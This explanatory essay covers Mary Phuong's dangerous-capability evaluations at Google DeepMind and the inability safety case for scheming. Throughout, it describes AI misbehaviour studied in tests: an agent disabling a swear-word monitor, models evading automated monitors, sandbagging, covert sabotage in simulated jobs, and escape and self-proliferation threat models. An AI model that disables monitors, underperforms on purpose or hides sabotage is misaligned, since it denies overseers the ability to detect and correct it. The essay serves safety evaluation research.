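# Mary Phuong on Evaluations as a Basis for AI Safety Decisions

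## Mary Phuong's work and the terms needed to follow it

Mary Phuong is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She led an early programme of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, such as breaking into computer systems or talking people into acting against their own interest. The work addresses what a developer or a government should know about a model before deciding that it is safe enough to train further or release. Phuong has argued publicly that developers should measure what a model can do before its abilities are great enough for anyone to cause serious harm with them, and should decide in advance which results will oblige them to act.

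Phuong has worked in this area since at least 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) credited her with leading a Google DeepMind project on manipulation. In its game, "Make-me-say", a language model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. In March 2024, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) piloted a wider set of tests on Google's Gemini models. That July, she explained the approach in a short talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, a meeting of 129 people from universities, companies, governments and nonprofits. She also sat on the workshop's five-member programme committee, according to the organisers' account, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024).

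In 2025 she published tests of two abilities a model would need for scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The abilities are stealth (getting round oversight) and situational awareness (working out the relevant facts about its circumstances). Her profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists this work and the earlier tests for catastrophic misuse as past projects. She is now on Google DeepMind's loss-of-control team, where she works on monitoring and security to keep models inside the company from causing severe harm, even if those models have bad aims.

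### Six terms and one example

One example, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, can illustrate the few technical terms that recur here. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published a safety policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

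A *threat model* is a description of how a model's capability could lead to a specific severe harm. A usable threat model includes an attacker, a target and the steps between them. For example, a criminal gang might use the model to find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network, write code to exploit it, move through the network unnoticed and lock the patient records for ransom. "AI could help hackers" is too vague to be a threat model, since nobody could work out from it what to test.

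Google DeepMind based its cyber threat model on real attacks. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists what every phase had cost, and they estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. The concern is that automation might let poorer groups mount attacks that only well-funded groups could once afford.

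Some threat models have no human attacker. In her talk, Phuong described one from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, earns money, and uses it to run more copies of itself. She called the related danger of self-proliferation perhaps one of the less likely ones. A threat model describes a possible path to harm, and people can disagree about how likely that path is while agreeing that it should be tested.

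*Critical capability level* is Google DeepMind's term for the level at which a capability could cause severe harm unless mitigations are in place. Starting from the threat models, the company's staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and look for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to make one of those paths work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the cyber level at the point where a model helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that can only explain a textbook flaw to a student falls well short of that level, but one that makes the hospital attack so cheap that many more gangs attempt it may reach that level or come close.

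The level therefore describes consequences in the world rather than a test score, so someone always has to judge what a score implies about the level.

The main evidence for that judgement comes from *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, whether or not it tends to do it. For cyberattack, the usual format is the Capture the Flag challenge, a puzzle in which the player breaks into a specially prepared system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Phuong told her audience that people design these puzzles mostly for entertainment and practice. Her team had an AI agent attempt them without human help. In the running example, evaluators would build a sealed imitation of the hospital's network, plant a flaw in it and see whether the model can reach the hidden file.

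A single puzzle tests only some of the skills a cyberattack can require. Shevlane and colleagues include discovering vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading human and automated detection under cyber-offense. Their list also includes inserting subtle bugs that someone could exploit later, which a model used as a coding assistant could do in the software it writes, without breaking into a network.

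An *alignment evaluation* tests what a model tends to do, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests what it is able to do. To test that last skill as a capability, evaluators could instruct the model to hide a bug in a program. If reviewers fail to find the bug, the evaluators have learned that the model can hide one. To test the model's tendencies, they could give it an ordinary programming job, say nothing about bugs, and leave it an easy opportunity to plant one. What the model does then is evidence about its tendencies.

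Refusals are also a matter of alignment. Shevlane and colleagues count a test of whether a model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities as an alignment evaluation. So a model that refuses to write attack code for the gang has done well on an alignment evaluation, but the evaluators still do not know whether it could have written the code, though it is easy to mistake the refusal for inability.

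Finding out takes *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do on a test through prompts, tools or training. A model that fails the hospital puzzle when given only a written question may solve it once evaluators give it a command line, let it run programs and see the errors, and allow it a hundred attempts. Evaluators may also train the model not to refuse. Phuong's talk included a real example, in which a group led by the computer scientist Daniel Kang had built language models into agents that could hack websites on their own and exploit real vulnerabilities, including zero-day ones, which the software's makers do not yet know about.

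Weak elicitation gives a low score that reflects the evaluators' effort more than the model's limits. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better. Google DeepMind therefore tries to test something close to the systems people will probably build with a model, with added software and extra computing power. It acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing the risk. Strong elicitation also creates a risk, because a technique that gets attack code out of one model may work for a criminal on a similar model. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise caution about sharing such techniques.

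If the results are worrying, the developer applies *mitigations*, measures that reduce risk. Google DeepMind distinguishes deployment mitigations from security mitigations. In the example, deployment mitigations would include training the model to refuse requests for attack code, monitoring its use for signs of an intrusion, verifying users' identities and closing the gang's account. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

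Google DeepMind recommends what it calls Security Level 2+ for models at the cyber level. This builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The company accepts that state actors might also want such a model, but it judges stricter security unwarranted because defenders can automate their work too and tighter controls would slow innovation.

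Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 illustrates most of these elements. On a set of cyber challenges pitched at an experienced professional, the model solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in the older version but none of the 13 in the newer version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had crossed an alert threshold but had not reached the critical capability level. It sets the alert threshold somewhat below that level so that a later model does not reach the level between assessments. It kept its mitigations in place as a precaution. Each version of the tasks alone would have suggested a very different level of ability, so the verdict depended heavily on how hard the tests were and on how the company's experts interpreted the results.

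Google has since moved on to the Gemini 4 models but still uses the same vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on elicitation, threat modelling and the assessment of critical capability levels.

### How directly each source shows her view

Much of Phuong's work is co-authored, and some of the documents most relevant to her subject are company policy. These sources are not equally good evidence of what she thinks.

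The July 2024 talk is the best evidence of Phuong's own views because the words are hers, though parts of it describe her employer's position. She told the audience that she would describe how things look "from a lab perspective", and when she said that "we" had committed to running evaluations and to applying mitigations once they trigger, she was reporting her employer's policy. At other points she gave her own judgement that the field lacked tests hard enough to justify drastic action, and that closing this gap was one of the main tasks ahead.

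An audience member pointed out that a biology professor could also help someone build a weapon, and asked whether people would ever agree on what counts as dangerous. Phuong said she hoped evaluations would help build agreement by demonstrating what might happen. She added that she did not necessarily see it as the lab's responsibility to drive that process, and guessed that it would take a broader conversation among many parties.

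The talk is limited as evidence because it was short, it is more than two years old, and Phuong has changed teams since. It shows what she thought in the middle of 2024.

The transcript is also more reliable than the organisers' summary. According to the summary in *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, Phuong cited a study in which groups with AI help planned "more effective" biological attacks, but her words were "slightly better". The summary also omits one of her more important remarks that day, that the link between the evaluations and the threat models was still "very rough".

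The papers she led come next. Her name is listed first of 25 on the 2024 paper, and in machine learning the first name usually belongs to the person who did or directed most of the work. Google DeepMind likewise cites the 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness under her name. Readers can reasonably treat the design of these tests and the main conclusions as a fair guide to how she thinks evaluation should work, though any single sentence may have come from a colleague. The papers are a better source than the talk for what the tests found, because in the talk she gave rounded figures in passing.

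*Model evaluation for extreme risks* is weaker evidence of Phuong's opinion than her talk, from which she could have dropped any sentence without asking anyone. The paper has 21 authors from a dozen institutions, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Phuong is the fourth. It recommends that policymakers make outside audits compulsory for highly capable models. Her signature shows that she could accept a paper containing that recommendation, but she may not have written it, might not have raised the matter unprompted, and might have preferred something milder or stronger. Co-authors of a long paper divide up the drafting and tend to settle on wording that all of them can sign. Someone who dislikes one recommendation out of many will usually let it pass rather than withdraw from the paper.

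The joint paper is most useful where it overlaps with something Phuong has said herself. For instance, Shevlane and colleagues argue that a set of dangerous-capability evaluations should span a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can follow a model's progress towards a danger threshold. In the talk, Phuong complained that her team had plenty of easy cyber tests but lacked very difficult ones, so it is fair to use the paper to fill in her reasoning on that point.

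Company policy is the least direct source for Phuong's own views. In her talk she described version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, which states what the company undertakes to do. An employee can explain such a document accurately without agreeing with every clause. The company has also revised it three times since. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted a blog post about the September 2025 revision that carried the names of Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan, but not Phuong's. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The April 2026 version has no separate domain for autonomy, widens biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and adds harmful manipulation. Phuong's 2024 remarks apply to version 1.0 and can't be taken as her view of the later versions.

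## Why she bases safety decisions on tests of what a model can do

Phuong opened her July 2024 talk by describing evaluations as work that technical researchers can do to help policy and governance go well. She then covered Google DeepMind's threat models, its tests, and what the company had promised to do when a model does too well on them. The four premises below are a reconstruction from passages of the talk. She did not present them as a formal argument, and their wording and order are not hers.

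1. *Severe harms require specific capabilities.* Phuong said that Google DeepMind's framework describes seven threat models, and that its tests try to imitate them.
2. *Tests can reveal those capabilities before anyone can use them for harm.* She said that evaluations should trigger "some amount of time before we think the capabilities actually become exploitable".
3. *A developer can tie test results to mitigations in advance.* She reported that the company had committed to apply mitigations once an evaluation triggers.
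4. *Results can persuade people outside the company.* She wanted tests that would be "convincing to various stakeholders", and hoped that demonstrations would help people agree on what is dangerous.

If all four hold, a developer that tests its models regularly will learn of a danger in time to act and will have evidence to show a government. Institutions strongly affect whether companies keep their promises and whether outsiders are persuaded. Readers can check the claims about capabilities and timing against how models have developed since she spoke.

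### From a missing capability to a safe model

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is more robust than evidence that it behaves well. A developer cannot know who will use its model or what they will want from it, but it can work out what a particular harm requires. If a gang needs a working exploit to attack a hospital and none of its members can write one, a model that cannot write one either will not help with that step, however determined the gang is. A model that can write exploits but refuses to do so becomes useful to the gang as soon as someone gets round the refusal.

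Phuong applied the same reasoning to models with bad aims of their own. According to Google DeepMind's summary of her 2025 work, a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans before it could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Evaluators can test for both abilities without first determining the model's aims.

A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is safe. Google DeepMind says its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry cover information that an attacker would need but that would not be enough to cause harm. Much laboratory skill is tacit, so a model can answer the questions well and still be little help with laboratory work. The company has therefore also looked at early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using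 language models with novices who had only the internet. In September 2025 the company changed its framework to give more weight to the additional harm a model could be expected to cause, and less to the model's capability in isolation.

People can also supply what a model lacks. In the OpenAI study that Phuong cited, people planned a biological attack with or without access to a language model, so the study measured what a person and a model could do together. A model that fails a whole task alone may still provide the one step a capable person could not manage, and an evaluator who tests only the model would miss this.

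The premise is weakest for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's threat models there include growing reliance on untrusted systems, and political instability if one country automates research far ahead of others. A geopolitical crisis doesn't clearly require any single skill, so the absence of one skill would not rule it out. The company calls these threat models abstract and uncertain, has no historical data for them, and sets the corresponding critical levels by overall judgement. The premise is sound for harms with known steps, such as a cyberattack, if someone has anticipated the attacker's path, but it is a working assumption for more diffuse harms.

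### What the 2024 tests found

Phuong and colleagues designed their 2024 pilot to look for dangerous capabilities while those capabilities were still weak. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cyber-security, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

To test persuasion and deception, the team had people talk one to one with a model. They studied how well it built rapport and whether it could covertly manipulate someone, sustain a set of lies, or openly argue a person into acting against their own interest. By November 2025, Google DeepMind had found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a comparison without generative AI, but it was not significantly better than earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold.

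The cyber-security tests gave an agent a command line and three sets of Capture the Flag puzzles, which varied in realism and difficulty. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the models, that the larger Ultra model solved various entry-level challenges, but that all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Google DeepMind has since retired all its cyber tests except the "key skills" set, because models had improved so much that the others added little information.

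To test for self-proliferation, the team gave agents tasks a model would need to complete to support itself. Agents had to create a Bitcoin wallet, build a product people would pay for, or edit a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations. Google reported that agents based on the Pro and Ultra models were not close to succeeding at most such tasks.

In one task, "Implement paper", the agent had to reproduce a piece of machine-learning research. Both Gemini 1.0 models failed every run, including those that started partway through. A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human baseline on average in tests of machine-learning research, but its best attempts beat the best expert solutions in two cases (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025). In October 2026 Google DeepMind concluded from its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved,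 but that the research process as a whole had not sped up significantly.

The self-reasoning tests checked whether an agent could work out facts about itself and its surroundings and act on them. In Phuong's example, the agent had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words in its output. To succeed, it had to notice the monitor and disable it. Google DeepMind now uses the stealth and situational-awareness tests from Phuong's 2025 work to check for these abilities. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

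### Why a pass or fail warns too late

Most of the dangerous tasks are long, and an agent can fail a long task by making one mistake. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 80% of the time. It will finish about 1% of its attempts, and ten attempts will probably all fail. If a new model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish about 36% of its attempts. An evaluator who recorded only whether the agent finished would miss the improvement between the two models and see a dangerous capability appear suddenly.

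When a model fails a test, an evaluator needs to know how soon its successors will pass. Phuong called this the time to trigger and said very little work was under way to measure it. Her team's initial work used three measures of partial progress, moving to the next when the previous one gave no useful signal.

**Subtasks.** The evaluators divide the task into stages and start the agent at each one, with the earlier stages already completed for it. They then multiply the success rates. With invented rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three stages:

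0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02

The agent would finish the whole task 2% of the time, so ten complete runs would all fail about 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). With ten runs at each stage, the agent would succeed about five times at the first, four times at the second and once at the third, so the evaluators could see how far it gets and where it fails. If a later model raised the success rate at the last stage to 30%, the overall rate would be 6%, and ten complete runs would still all fail more than half the time. Ten runs of the last stage alone would now produce about three successes.

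The multiplication assumes that the agent must pass every stage in the given order. That fits the Bitcoin task, where an agent has to download the software, create a wallet and then generate an address. It fits the product-building task less well, because an agent could install the web software before or after signing up for the data service. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using OpenAI models on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs of each and 100 runs per stage. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every stage in order, the estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any correct final answer, as a real attacker would, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval on seven tasks. The method consistently underestimated the success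 rate, so a developer relying on it would expect dangerous capabilities to appear later than they do.

A record of complete failure is also easy to misread. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed the "Implement paper" result, in which both models failed all ten runs at every stage. That record implies a chance of success below 1 in 2,700, but a persistent user can try many times. For a task with four stages and ten failures at each, they calculated how many tries at individual stages an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. They assumed in both cases that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in use than in the test.

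**A human choosing among outputs.** When an agent cannot get through a stage, evaluators can have it produce several possible next actions and rank them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one likely to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Phuong and colleagues measured that help in bits:

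help at one step = log₂(i × (i + 1)), where i is the position of the chosen action

Each bit of help halves the agent's estimated chance of succeeding alone. If the expert picks the first, third, first and second actions over four steps, the help totals 1 + 3.58 + 1 + 2.58, or about 8.2 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 288 chance. If a later model needs help only at the last step, where the expert again picks the second action, the total falls to about 5.6 bits, or a 1 in 48 chance.

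The later model in this example still receives three bits for the three steps where its first suggestion was good. Højmark and colleagues identified this as the main flaw in the formula, which halves the estimated chance of success even at a step where almost any action would work. An agent that made the right first choice at each of 20 easy steps would score 20 bits, which implies a less than one in a million chance of success, even though it might succeed every time. In their experiments, the estimates had little relation to actual success rates and were always too low.

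If both measures fail, a human writes out a solution and the evaluators calculate how likely the model was to produce it. If the solution has four actions and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the product is 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. This is a lower bound on the model's ability, since the model might solve the task in a different way.

Evaluators can combine these measures because a success rate can be converted into bits. In the three-stage example, rates of 0.5 and 0.4 convert to 1 and 1.3 bits. If the agent never passed the last stage alone and needed 8.2 bits of help there, the total would be 10.5 bits. Phuong hoped that this total would change fairly smoothly from model to model, so that her team could plot it and predict when an evaluation would trigger. If the total fell from 10.5 to 8 bits in six months and kept falling at that rate, it would reach one bit,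 a 50% success rate, about 17 months later.

The errors that Højmark and colleagues found make such a forecast doubtful. When an agent first completes a stage alone, the evaluators stop counting expert help and use the agent's actual success rate. If the expert's help had overstated the difficulty, the total could drop suddenly, much as a pass-or-fail result changes suddenly. The subtask method is still useful for tasks with a fixed order, and all three measures can show whether one model is closer than another, but they are not accurate enough to forecast a date.

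### The trend, the forecasts and what happened

In the talk, Phuong said progress was rapid. She said scores had risen by about 20% on most of the tests and about 10% on some measures of persuasion between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were released two or three months apart. She did not say whether she meant percentage points or relative gains. Her team then raised scores further through better elicitation. She concluded that the field needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action.

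She also described an exercise from late 2023 in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated when frontier models would reach certain critical capability levels. They expected models to reach some of these levels in 2025 or 2027. Google DeepMind did not publish its framework until May 2024, so the forecasters must have worked from an earlier description of them.

The faster models improve, the further below the critical level Google DeepMind should set the alert threshold for an early-warning evaluation. If scores rise by 4 points a month and assessments are six months apart, the threshold should be at least 24 points below the critical level. If scores start rising twice as fast, that gap covers only three months.

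Gemini models have reached alert thresholds as follows, with dates taken from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from ConductAtlas's summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). ConductAtlas is a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Model | Alert threshold reached | What followed |
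|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Cyber | More frequent testing and faster work on mitigations; extra tests put the model below the critical level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber and CBRN | The company could not at first rule out the CBRN critical level; later analysis put the model below it |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | Mitigations continued for cyber and, as a precaution, for CBRN |
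| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber | Mitigations continued; the model was below the cyber critical level |

The cyber results support Phuong's claim about timing. The alert came less than a year after her talk, and eight months later Google DeepMind still judged its newest Pro model below the critical level. The company had time to test more often and strengthen its mitigations.

The CBRN results are less encouraging. When a model first reached the alert threshold, the company could not immediately rule out that it had also reached the critical level. An early warning is supposed to come before the critical level, and the company could not be sure that this one had. Its rule in such cases is to apply mitigations as if the model might have reached that level, which protects the public but doesn't give the developer the preparation time Phuong had in mind.

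The threshold also changed. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet it did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in between, and says the new version is better calibrated to real harm. That may be right, but the revision means the results don't show a simple trend from one model to the next, which an estimate of time to trigger requires.

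According to the company's own assessments, no Gemini model had reached a critical level by November 2025, so the earliest forecasts were somewhat too early for Google's models. But the forecasters were asked about frontier models in general, and other developers define their levels differently. The forecasts for 2027 can't be judged yet.

In an April 2026 update to its post on the revised framework, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains to identify less extreme risks sooner. It applied them to CBRN risks and loss of control in its October 2026 assessment of Gemini 4 Argon.

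## How much a test result proves

A developer who bases a safety decision on a test may infer that a model is dangerous because it passed, that it lacks a capability because it failed, or that it is safe because it lacks the capability. Each inference needs different evidence, and a test can be good enough for one and nearly useless for another.

Evaluators who infer danger from a pass have to show that the task resembles a difficult part of a real attack and that the model gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro gave generally accurate answers to Google DeepMind's open-ended questions on CBRN topics, but the answers added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. A score for accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the danger. Outside testers found that the model's help with chemistry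 and biology could save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes counterproductive.

Evaluators can infer from a failure that a model lacks a capability only if they tried hard to bring it out, over enough attempts and in enough different settings, and the model was also trying to succeed.

To infer that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, evaluators need to know that every path to the harm requires that capability and that nobody else will supply it. Google DeepMind makes this inference in its April 2026 framework, where it considers a model acceptable if it is below every capability level, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harms. This inference covers only the harms the company has thought of. The inability also has to last until the next assessment, while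 the developer is working to make its models more capable.

### Tests set below the level of danger

Phuong called the link between her own tests and the threat models "very rough", and told her audience in July 2024 that the tests were not "at threshold". An at-threshold evaluation is hard and realistic enough that passing it would by itself justify strong action, such as stopping a release, while passing an early-warning evaluation justifies only a closer look.

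In Phuong's self-proliferation tests, an agent that sets up a Bitcoin wallet has completed one task that an escaped model would need to do. An at-threshold test might require the agent to earn enough money, inside a sealed environment, to pay for several weeks of its own computing. Failing the wallet task would be reassuring if the evaluators had elicited the model well, since a model that can't set up a wallet is unlikely to be able to self-proliferate. Passing it would leave most of the threat model untested.

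Since Phuong spoke, the link between evaluation results and real-world risk has become closer for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind now uses its cyber results to estimate how much a model would reduce attackers' costs, and it can compare that estimate with the costs of real attacks it has studied. For CBRN risks, it still calls the relation between model evaluations and real-world risk an open question.

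Critics thought the link was particularly weak in the persuasion tests. In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, one reader argued that much of the difficulty for an AI acting on its own would be deciding whom to influence and what to influence them to do. A team member replied that in other threat models people would make those choices and leave the persuading to the AI. The critic accepted that such misuse was plausible but doubted that the tests would predict success in politics, and suggested testing political persuasion directly. The team member answered that simple, general and cheap tests have value too. Both agreed that the results supported only limited conclusions, though the team member thought them well worth reporting.

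The reply answers the objection about choosing targets, because a political campaign or an extremist group could easily choose them itself. But it doesn't show that success in persuading study volunteers predicts success in persuading voters or potential recruits, and without that evidence a high persuasion score is weak evidence of danger.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

Phuong also reported that her team had raised scores by about another 30% within a few weeks through elicitation alone. That was more than most scores had gained from one Gemini model to the next.

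Suppose a test has an alert threshold of 60 points out of 100. One evaluator gives the model a plain prompt and records a score of 50, below the threshold. A colleague then spends three weeks adding tools, rewriting the instructions and allowing more attempts. Phuong's 30% would raise the score to 65 if it is a relative gain, or to 80 if it is a gain in percentage points. Either way, the model would now be over the threshold with the same weights. If the first score were 45, a relative gain would raise it to 58.5, just below the threshold, while a gain in percentage points would raise it to 75, well above.

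A threshold therefore means little unless the developer also specifies how hard evaluators must try to elicit the model's capabilities. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to allow for better elicitation by outsiders as well as for better models. In the earlier example, model progress alone required a gap of 24 points. If outsiders could also get 15 points more out of the same model than the evaluators did, the gap should be 39 points.

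Google DeepMind treats AI research as an exception because it does not expect other groups to put much more effort into automating that research than it does. It can therefore use its own experience of working with a model as evidence of what the model can do. The same reasoning would be unsafe for cyberattacks, where criminals and states may spend far longer working with a model than its evaluators did.

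### The argument from inability

Phuong's most ambitious use of tests that a model failed is in her 2025 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. She and her co-authors argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. This is an inability safety case, an argument that a model is safe because tests show it lacks the capabilities the harm requires.

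Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm.
2. The company will oversee its AI at least as well as it oversees people, so a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the best humans.
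3. The model would also need basic situational awareness.
4. The tests reflect these abilities well enough that a model which does badly on them lacks the abilities.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tests.

Since the harm is supposed to require both abilities, the model is safe if it lacks either one.

The paper's five stealth tests cover concealing one's actions, getting past an automated monitor, breaking rules strategically over a long task, responding to patterns of oversight, and swaying a person's decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on concealment and on getting past the monitor, which Barrett and colleagues consider the two most informative tests. The human comparison scores came from very few people and were noisy. Models did much better at swaying decisions, succeeding without detection 35–56% of the time.

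The eleven tests of situational awareness mostly check whether an agent notices and deals with a constraint in its computing environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do so reliably.

#### What the tests support

Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months on the review. Phuong clarified the main claim for them before they began. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standards a deployment decision would require.

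They found that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on these tests, but only weakly support the more important claim that it lacks the abilities it would need for scheming in real use.

The difference depends on how likely a capable model would be to fail. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or to lack basic situational awareness, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model that has it would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability of inability from 50% to 95%:

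0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

If a model that has it would still fail half the time, perhaps because it handles the tools badly, the same failure raises the probability to only about 66%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.66

These figures are invented. Barrett and colleagues compared the evidence in this way but published no numerical estimates, because they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective.

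They had good reason to think a capable model might fail. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests check for essentially the same realisation, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. All the tests run in similar computing environments, and most last a single session. A model that learned about its circumstances over many sessions, or from its instructions, could fail the tests and still know what it needed to.

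Barrett and colleagues also object that safety engineers commonly require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this with 95% confidence through trials alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. No developer could meet that standard by testing a model's behaviour. The objection therefore applies equally to every argument of this type, and is a reason to add other kinds of evidence.

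#### Whether the harm needs stealth

The premise about ordinary oversight is weaker than the test results. Barrett and colleagues found that the paper supported it with a short analogy to human employees and no worked examples, and they gave counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

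The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so neither shows that a schemer could do the same on purpose. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. A misaligned model might need to hide very little if its sabotage looked like a mistake.

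If stealth is unnecessary for some severe harms, it is no longer enough to show that a model lacks just one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. A model that is aware of its situation but not very stealthy could persuade staff to relax their oversight, and a stealthy model with little awareness could get the missing facts from its users. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer show the model lacks both abilities.

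Phuong and her co-authors raised several of these difficulties. They noted that an AI might act too fast for people to follow, get more chances to cause harm than an employee would, or write code its reviewers don't understand. They also noted that a company might save money by overseeing AI less closely than it oversees people. They still expected the argument to hold in the near future. Their results suggest that a long covert campaign by Gemini 2.5 Pro is less likely, but they provide much less assurance against a single harmful change that a tired reviewer approves.

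### Whether the argument holds for later models

The safety case was meant to cover immediate successors for about four months. About six months after the paper, Google DeepMind ran the tests again on Gemini 3 Pro. Its published results cover only four stealth challenges, although the original suite has five.

The situational-awareness total, 3 out of 11, is hard to interpret because nine of the tests are alike. The model could have passed three of those nine, showing one ability unreliably, or one of the nine and both of the other tests, showing three abilities once each.

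Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for misalignment, meaning the company judged that the model still lacked what it would need to cause severe harm. The company also described the research as nascent and set no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept in this area, so outsiders can't tell how much better the model would have had to score to change the company's conclusion.

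Google DeepMind has since prepared for the inability argument to fail. Its April 2026 framework includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. The company can still accept the risk from a model that reaches this level if mitigations reduce the risk enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies the risk depends on. The second option requires evidence about what the model tends to do, which the inability argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

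*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a Gemini 2.5 coding agent working for a company called Robot-Corp. Inability is only one part of its safety case, and the paper expects to drop that part from any future version. The 2025 results cannot show whether the argument holds for much later models such as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind assessed in October 2026, so those models need their own test results.

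### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort test results. The model may behave better in an alignment evaluation than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

The recent paper *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a system that places models in simulated jobs to see whether they commit sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set to look harder for failures. Gemini 3 models produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. When a model recognised that a scenario was a test, it usually acted more safely, but sometimes the recognition led it to misbehave.

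The measured rate of misbehaviour could therefore be too low, if the model behaves well because it has spotted the test, or too high, if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic has reported evidence of the first problem in a Claude Opus model, which misbehaved more when researchers intervened to make it mention less often that it was being tested.

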